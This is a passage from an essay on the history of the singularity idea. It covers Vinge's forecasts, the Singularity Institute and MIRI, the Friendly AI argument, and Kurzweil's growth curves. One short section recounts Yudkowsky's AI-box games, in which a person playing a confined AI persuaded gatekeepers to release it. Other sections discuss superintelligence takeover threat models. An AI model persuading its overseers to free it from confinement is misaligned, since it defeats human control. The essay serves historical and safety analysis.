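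### Improving people instead

Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people with technology, was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggested projects included mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, portable access to networks, and experiments in which animal embryos would develop around artificial neural structures. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might lead to the singularity first.

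So far Vinge has been wrong about which road is easier, since AI is far ahead. The internet has not itself become intelligent, though text written by its users became the main training material for language models. Brain implants remain largely medical. Vinge wrote that a connection of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could not otherwise communicate freely. In a Fox News interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, described three quadriplegic patients who could control a phone and a computer by thought.

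Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge wrote in his abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. In the body of the lecture he went further and predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

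The stronger thirty-year prediction failed. The thirty years ended at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that was impressive but well short of superhuman intelligence. The claim about "means" is harder to judge, because if later versions of the same methods lead to superintelligence, someone could argue that the means existed by 2023. But nobody could have confirmed that at the time, and a claim this flexible deserves little credit.

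The window from 2005 to 2030 is still open. Nobody created a superhuman intelligence before 2005, and the later limit is four years away. By December 2026 AI systems had overtaken the best people in parts of mathematics and programming, and had solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The forecast has therefore come true in some domains, but no system yet outperforms people across the full range of human abilities. Vinge expected the human era to end only after superhuman intelligence existed, so that part of the forecast is not due either. In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, he again predicted that computers would attain superhuman power within "the next thirty years", which extended the thirty-year deadline to 2026 and brought back the ambiguity he had tried to remove.

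Vinge also listed signs that people should see before the singularity. He expected automation to reach increasingly high-level work, which it has, and "true technological unemployment" to follow, which has not yet happened on a large scale. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work.

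In 1998 he proposed a different obstacle, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in computers would therefore add the same amount of effectiveness. He did not claim that the rule was true, and he left "effectiveness" undefined. The rule resembles Thorstad's later complaint that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in ability, and it has the same problem, which is that the result depends on the scale used to measure the gains.

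Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems began to depend on non-deterministic, biological approaches, a singularity was likely, and he thought this might be visible in "ten or fifteen years". Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, began to take over AI research around 2012, fourteen years later. This prediction was better than his famous thirty-year forecast. He continued to take seriously the possibility that no singularity would occur, and *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his 2007 talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

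### Is the future unknowable?

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. An open debate followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good was invited but did not contribute.

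Many of the commentators objected to the claim that nobody can know what comes after superhuman intelligence. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, Vinge had said without qualification that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Bostrom pointed out that a person can expect superintelligence and very fast progress without accepting that people can know nothing about the aftermath. He also thought the claim did harm, because people who can't tell which of their actions would help have no reason to try to improve the aftermath. He argued that they could know a good deal about it, because people will build the first superintelligences and can influence what those systems value, and a system with very advanced technology will reshape the world to suit its values. Anyone who can predict the values can therefore predict the broad outcome. Bostrom allowed that the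 builders might make a serious mistake, and that a superintelligence could in principle want only to turn the universe into park benches. His method of prediction is much less useful if such mistakes are likely.

Hanson disputed Vinge's frequent analogy that people would understand superhumans about as well as goldfish understand people. He rejected the idea that each level of intelligence is incomprehensible to those below it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, but people can think abstractly and, with enough explanation, can follow many ideas they could never have invented. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any single member. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but Bill Clinton was the strong favourite. Physics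 also rules some things out, and even a superintelligence could probably not send signals faster than light.

In his replies, Vinge restated the claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with enormous unconscious machinery that gave it extraordinarily good "intuition". This was a large concession, because people can still plan for a future that is merely harder to understand. Vinge wrote that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans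 would be like.

### The argument about speed

In the lecture, Vinge had wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence. More, who predicted a "surge" instead of a singularity, doubted both steps behind this timetable. He expected human-level AI at some point, but saw no reason why superintelligence should follow quickly, since humans already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not found a way to raise it. He also thought superintelligence would change the world gradually. However fast it could think, it would have to wait for experiments, raise money and secure the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

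The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the related point that some resistance always prevents real processes from becoming infinite. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. Brin, another novelist with a background in physics, thought a singularity quite likely and saw self-destruction or a retreat to a more traditional society as the alternatives. Vinge also considered self-destruction plausible, and warned that even the outcome Brin favoured could still include the destruction of humanity.

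Vinge based his forecast of rapid progress on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, whereas humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster still, and he inferred that progress would speed up by a similarly dramatic amount.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email list, accepted the milder claim about predictability but questioned this one. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman AI might transform the world beyond recognition over the next billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first such AI. Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past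 hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if total computing power determined growth and kept rising at its current pace, the economy would double only about every two years. He doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge, though it would mean growth of about 41% a year, more than ten times the usual rate for the world economy.

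Vinge never produced the analysis that Hanson wanted. On 16 September he posted a list of outcomes in order of likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff first. He put no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to little more than the claim that big changes will follow superhuman intelligence. That was fair on timing, since Vinge had given a reason to expect some acceleration but no way to calculate how much. But Hanson's evidence was also limited, because it came from a period in which people did the research and computers were only their tools. Neither man had a measure like r, the returns to research effort, which might have connected the speed of the researchers to the difficulty of the research. The years up to 2026 look closer to More's surge, but Vinge's claim was about what happens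 after superhuman intelligence arrives, and nobody can test that yet.

### "Event horizon" in 2025

Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to become "a commonplace" as the event got closer, and it has become one among the heads of AI companies. In 2025 Musk, who runs xAI, posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", which he defined, according to the Washington Examiner, as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

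Vinge had used the black hole as an image of what people cannot see, but Musk uses it for something they cannot undo, since nothing that crosses an event horizon can come back. In January 2026 he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", in remarks that LaPresse (2026) reported, and he confidently predicted that an age of abundance would follow. Altman seems to mean much the same. He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but noted that people still die of disease and that robots do not yet walk the streets. He wrote that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". This fits the image, since a person who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon.

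Fortune (2025) described Altman's event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The opening sentence of his post does not mention self-improvement. Later he calls the use of AI tools to build better AI an early form of it, but distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

By the summer of 2026 both men had gone further and claimed that the singularity had arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported that Musk cited a string of AI achievements in mathematics and computer science. Altman told an interviewer that, for the first time in "more than a decade", he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced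 much further on some than on others. He doubted that there would ever be a single moment of singularity, and ruled one out for this decade. The uneven progress he describes is a good reason to think that AI has not yet met Vinge's condition of greater-than-human intelligence. It gives much less support to his prediction that no singularity will happen this decade.

Altman's main reason for confidence in 2025 was that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", because researchers already had the scientific insights behind systems such as GPT-4. If he is right, companies can continue towards superintelligence without another breakthrough of that size, but they or governments may still be able to stop the work. To justify calling the present a point of no return, Altman and Musk would also need something like Vinge's argument from competition, which depends on what governments can agree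 to and enforce.

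## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

Vinge thought competition would bring about the singularity whether or not people wanted it. Yudkowsky, who first came across the word in a book of Vinge's stories, badly wanted it to happen. On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he published the *Singularitarian Principles*, for people who would work towards the event, and *The Plan to Singularity*, which he called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to it. In July he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within three years he had concluded that the AI he originally meant to build would have wiped out humanity.

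### The Singularitarian Principles

The extended edition contains nine principles. Yudkowsky had first tried to write each one as an absolute test, but most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He marked the four that survived as definitional:

- Singularity: what people believe about the event shapes them, but it should make little difference to what they do. Someone who expects an economic boom that ends hunger should divide their efforts in much the same way as someone who expects machines to turn the whole planet into computers.
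- Activism: this is the requirement to work for the event, which Yudkowsky treated as a matter of degree. He scored people who help when an opportunity comes up at 25%, those who look for opportunities at 50%, and those who plan and create them at 80%.
- Ultratechnology: the singularity is a natural event with a technological cause. Religious believers could join if their beliefs did not affect the engineering. Pressing a button counted as technology and chanting a spell counted as magic.
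- Globalism: this is the requirement of a shared fate. It does not demand altruism, and people could even join in the hope of becoming gods if they believed that everyone else could too.

The other five describe what Yudkowsky thought most singularitarians believed. Under Independence, each person pursues the singularity as a personal goal and accepts no one's authority, including his. Under Intelligence, he argued that a smarter mind would find moral arguments that people have not discovered, just as people today can follow arguments that would have been beyond a Neanderthal. Apotheosis is the hope of endless life and growth for every human being. He wrote that this could never be a promise, but he contrasted it with the 150,000 people dying every day.

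Solidarity contains his main case for speed. He argued that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can choose only which comes first. He particularly feared a war fought with nanotechnology, and thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn people now living to die of old age. He even suggested that if every possible superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, building one might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying "in the creation of something better" was less pointless than the alternatives.

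The last principle, Nonsuppression, rejects using force to stop other people's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a short global war, yet he opposed banning or even regulating it. He thought a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would lead to laws against AI. He also thought technologists who feared each other's projects would waste time on sabotage, and he doubted that anyone understood the future well enough to know which inventions would be needed.

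He last revised the text on 19 April 2001, the day after he released a draft of his first long work on AI safety, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the revised text, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to have goals that are good for humanity, had made matters "a bit more complicated". The case for speed in the *Principles* depends heavily on the belief that a superintelligence would do the right thing. He later gave up that belief, and he counts the text among his obsolete early work.

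### Why the founder changed his mind

The other two founders were Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI, as the institute is now called, says they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality.

Yudkowsky had worked out an argument for this in 1997, which he later reconstructed and rejected in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument was that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect the decision. Someone who is 90% sure that nothing matters should therefore decide entirely on the basis of the other 10%. If life does have a meaning, people need a superintelligence to find it for them, because philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years. If the superintelligence kills everyone, either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right and there are no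 grounds for objecting.

The cancellation is valid, but the argument leaves out the possibility that things matter to human beings even though no chain of reasoning would make an arbitrary machine care about them. A superintelligence could then understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it. Yudkowsky later identified the hidden assumption as the belief that any mind that works out what it should do is compelled to do it.

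Yudkowsky gave up the position slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This fits the mission on the institute's early tax forms, which was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Safety was part of the project almost from the start, but the founders were still in a hurry. As late as 2001, Yudkowsky intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

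Yudkowsky broke with his earlier views in late 2002, prompted, by his own embarrassed account, by a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story featured a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any mind being involved. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described comparing this device with human intelligence and natural selection and seeing that each was an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. The range depends on what the process is set to produce, and a process can be good at steering toward a bad outcome. He then looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

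Yudkowsky decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had known humanity could die out but had never felt that the singularity itself could go wrong. He wrote all these recollections in 2008 and warned that he was unsure of the order of events. One reader remembered the change happening about a year earlier. The surviving documents suggest that it happened in stages. By June 2001 he was already asking, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whether an AI would be "helpful or hostile", and MIRI dates its change of focus to about 2003.

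### The Friendly AI argument

Yudkowsky gives a short version of the argument on his website. With the lesson of 2002 added, it runs:

1. People will probably build an AI that can improve itself, and its intelligence will then rise far above the human level.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals, so this AI could pursue almost anything, and few of the goals it might have would be good for people.
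3. An AI that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die.
4. The goals of the first such AI may therefore determine the future of all intelligent life that began on Earth.
5. So its designers must give it the right goals before it begins to improve itself.

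The second step has held up best. Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that human minds do not maximise a single quantity and that AI systems need not either. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. But the step requires only that people could build a powerful AI with bad goals, and nobody has found a reason why they couldn't.

The third step is less secure, because Gandhi knows what he values and what the pill does, whereas an AI whose goals emerged from training might know neither and could change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty and made it his main research programme to develop a formal theory of how a mind could safely modify itself. The fourth step assumes that the first self-improving AI would leave every rival far behind, which Hanson disputed in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

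For years the institute did not set out its whole argument in one place. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became its director of research in 2007, later complained about this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten human survival, but not the institute's much stronger claim that disaster was likely unless someone first proved a design safe. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for that claim, so he had to construct one himself. This was a fair criticism of how the institute presented its case, but it did not show that the argument was wrong.

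### Who gave the institute a mandate?

If the argument is correct, whoever programs the first superintelligence makes a choice for everyone. The institute, which nobody had elected, hoped to be the group that did so. The technoprogressive sociologist Hughes called it messianic.

Its most persistent critic on this point was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that leaving out the political process was a fundamental error. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, and said that no supporter of regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness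 analysis*, admitted that he did not have all the answers, but argued for regulation on the grounds that unregulated AI was very likely to be unsafe.

The challenge was reasonable, since a bad law could make things worse, but it did not answer the objection. Even if no legislature knows how to regulate AI, that doesn't entitle a private group to settle the matter for everyone else.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a better answer, called coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would instruct the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and to act on the wishes that people would then share, rather than write their own values into it. This limits how far the programmers can impose their preferences, but they must still decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and when to switch the machine on. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective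 Volition Theory*, considered the proposal an improvement on the earlier guidelines but thought it still discounted politics before the singularity.

In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, that he was less worried about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that served "its wealthy and powerful human masters". He considered the political problems harder than the technical ones. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that the institute nonetheless gave him its prize for the best AI safety paper that December and made him a research associate. But the institute's 2013 mission statement still reserved the option to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

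### Papers, summits and money

The institute never came close to building such a machine. In July 2001 it began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003. Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that people could not keep a superintelligence confined. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, while a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could refuse to release it. Both gatekeepers he faced in 2002 let him out, though two informal games prove little about real AI systems.

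Timelines Wiki records that the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Its most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began as a one-day event at Stanford University in May 2006 and continued until 2012. Kurzweil, Bostrom and the investor Peter Thiel spoke at the first summit, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement. Hibbard complained that none of the speakers there wanted to regulate AI without banning it. Hughes spoke in 2007, Vinge in 2008 and Chalmers in 2009.

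Yudkowsky spent much of this period writing about human reasoning, first on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* and from 2009 on LessWrong. He hoped to attract people who could do the research, and LessWrong became one of the institute's main sources of recruits. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through his Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing in 2010.

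The institute's early donations were small. Over the winter of 2005–06 Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, then joined the board of advisers. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's first matching offer. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute and advised against donating to it. Open Philanthropy, which he also co-founded, later became one of the institute's largest funders and gave it $7.7 million in 2020.

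By the end of 2012 the institute had published more than thirty research papers. Muehlhauser announced in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute now had enough supporters to "Pivot to Research". A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training in reasoning. Singularity University, also separate from the institute and co-founded by Kurzweil, bought the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name.

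The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Yudkowsky had his own reasons to drop the old name. He writes on his website that "singularity" has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

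### DeepMind, OpenAI and the race

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. They were founding the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman at a time when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Hassabis has told interviewers that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and that Thiel then invited the founders to present their plans. The journalist Keach Hagey, in a 2025 Wired extract from her biography of Altman, emphasises Yudkowsky's part in bringing Thiel and the founders together. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn invested too. Google bought the company in 2014.

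The meeting and the investment are documented, but the claim that DeepMind would have failed or started much later without them is an inference. Legg did not get his ambition from the Summit. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he told Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing safety first was unlikely to be the first to build one. Another reader replied that there is no point in building it sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

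The connection with OpenAI is less direct. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not prevent the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The two men and several others launched OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it. In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate human-level AI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind to get funding and being "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knows his own motives, but he gave no details, and he may have enjoyed the irony of crediting Yudkowsky, who was by then a prominent critic of OpenAI.

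Other links show only that people knew each other. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute's work. Christiano, who later led safety research at OpenAI, was one of four participants in the institute's first research workshop in November 2012, according to MIRI (2013).

In the cases of DeepMind and OpenAI, the people who warned about superintelligence probably helped to start the race to build it. The institute supplied contacts, and the Friendly AI argument may have supplied a motive. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will determine the future, and who trusts their own group more than its rivals, has a reason to try to build it first. Altman's email follows this reasoning. Yudkowsky had criticised this reasoning in 2008, when he wrote that AI developers found the prospect of losing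 to a competitor more real than the prospect of killing everyone by mistake.

Altman's superlative is much harder to justify, because modern AI also needed fast graphics chips, huge amounts of text and decades of academic research on neural networks, none of which depended on the institute. Without the institute, the race would probably still have begun, though perhaps later or with different companies. Describing the founders simply as people who warned of the danger is also misleading, because in 2000 they were trying to speed AI up.

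### Yudkowsky's position since 2020

From 2013 the institute worked mainly on mathematical problems in AI safety, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-based programme. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the newer programme had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, enforced by international agreement, which was the kind of specific regulation he had earlier challenged Hibbard to name.

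MIRI (2024) considers an "extinction-level catastrophe" extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend the most advanced AI research. By August 2025 it was using its website to call for a halt to all AI development until researchers know how to give a superintelligence safe goals. It also admitted there that its own efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency". The following month Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

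Yudkowsky still does not oppose superintelligence as such. MIRI said in January 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed one. He and Soares think that people at their present level of ability should not even try to make a superintelligence safe. They want to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Vinge proposed a similar alternative in 1993. Such enhancement is probably decades away, so the moratorium would have to last a long time.

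Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium is nearly the opposite of Nonsuppression. He came to support it because he lost confidence in the alternatives, first in the natural goodness of a superintelligence and later in researchers' ability to make one safe in time, not because he decided that governments were wiser than he had thought. In 2008 he still considered the standard warnings about regulating technology "more or less correct". His old warning that a ban would push the work into secret or hostile hands therefore still applies to his own proposal. A moratorium would have to cover every country able to build the necessary computers and include ways to detect violations.

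## Ray Kurzweil's growth curves and dated predictions

Kurzweil forecasts by extending long growth curves, and his two main dates, 2029 and 2045, are still to come. A 1960 population forecast that also extended a long growth curve is a useful comparison because its date has passed, and because its curve matched nearly two thousand years of data before it failed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November, found that world population followed a curve that would reach infinity at about the date given in the paper's full title, Friday, 13 November 2026.

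### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster and his two colleagues worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. The Illinois group suggested that human beings are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its percentage growth rate should rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. If t is the year, the fitted population N is:

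N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left, and as it approaches zero, N approaches infinity. The decimal .87 points to mid-November, but the margin of error was plus or minus five and a half years. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke.

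The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, 8% below the real figure, and 26.6 billion for 2020, more than three times the real figure. The United Nations numbers in this table come from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
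| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula gives a population of 205 billion for the start of 2026. The actual population that October was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the world's population was still ahead of the doomsday formula in 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had stopped rising thirty years earlier. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) puts the peak at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963, and the rate has halved since. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The population grew faster than the formula in the 1960s, and the lead it built up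 hid the slowdown from anyone who looked only at the total.

The rate fell because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for this, which is true of the equation but unfair to the paper. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the average family to just above two children. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and favoured heavy taxes on larger families. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* as a tongue-in-cheek warning against assuming that a society will keep behaving as it has. Biology would have broken the trend in any case, because a year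 before doomsday the formula requires the population to grow at a rate of about 100% a year.

This type of growth is called hyperbolic. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time and the quantity is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half of the time left before a fixed date. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, so infinitely many doublings fit within the 64 years, as in Solomonoff's scenario. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, in the models of AI research that descend from Good's argument.

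Later researchers have refitted the population data, with mixed results. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that no single hyperbola fits estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster, and the steep hyperbola began only around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels. That hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but the data stopped following it after 2000. An earlier refit by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, which Yakovenko discusses, tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a curve close to a simple hyperbola each time, so the data do not determine the date very well.

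Yakovenko predicts that the population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. This already looks doubtful, since the UN count has passed that number (he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower) and the UN projection cited by Our World in Data shows growth continuing until 2086. Von Foerster's group had calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecaster needs to understand the cause of the growth to judge whether that cause will continue, however certain the narrowing margins make the prediction look.

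### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves faster as it gets better because engineers use each generation to make the next. Progress with any particular method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, and then levelling off as the method reaches its limits. By then engineers have a strong incentive to find a replacement, which starts its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves together form an exponential curve.

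Kurzweil's main evidence is the cost of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and he expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional chips or something similar would take over. On his figures, growth was faster than exponential, because the time computing power per dollar took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

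He explained this with a small model in which computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. Both then grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, producing what he calls a double exponential. That result follows from his assumptions, but an algebra mistake in the essay leads to a slower curve, in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. Both curves stay finite at every date, so Kurzweil's law, unlike von Foerster's equation, contains no mathematical singularity, and his dates must be based on something else.

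Kurzweil's dated predictions come from comparing computers with brains. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 20 million billion calculations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this figure by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy it around 2023. Supercomputers reached it two or three years late. The $1,000 prediction was further off. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card in early 2023, the RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599 and could do about 83 trillion ordinary calculations per second, or about 660 trillion in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Per $1,000, that is between 1/400 and 1/50 of what he predicted. Measured from Kurzweil's own figure for 2000, computing power per dollar had doubled every 16 to 19 months, which is impressive exponential growth, but the growth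 rate had stopped rising.

Kurzweil rightly replies to complaints about his estimate of the brain's computing power that large errors hardly matter when growth is exponential. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, computers need ten more doublings, which take ten years at his pace and about fifteen at the slower one. This reply works only for hardware. He acknowledged that enough computing power is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and there was no similar curve for predicting when the software would arrive.

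Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. He thought scanners would improve until they could record every relevant detail of a living brain, and that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would do this from inside its capillaries. This was an assumption about biology and engineering, and little has come of it so far. He also mentioned another route: engineers would train large neural networks, and computers would learn to read by themselves in the second decade of the century and could then read "all of the world's literature". This is much closer to how companies built the language models of the 2020s.

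Kurzweil's claim that human-level AI would lead to something greater rests on argument rather than measurement. A machine that matched people in general ability would keep the advantages computers already have, so it could work faster, remember everything and copy a skill to other machines in seconds. Kurzweil concluded that it would "necessarily soar past" human intelligence. The advantages are real, but how quickly they would add up depends on the answers to the questions Good's critics raised about research and experiments.

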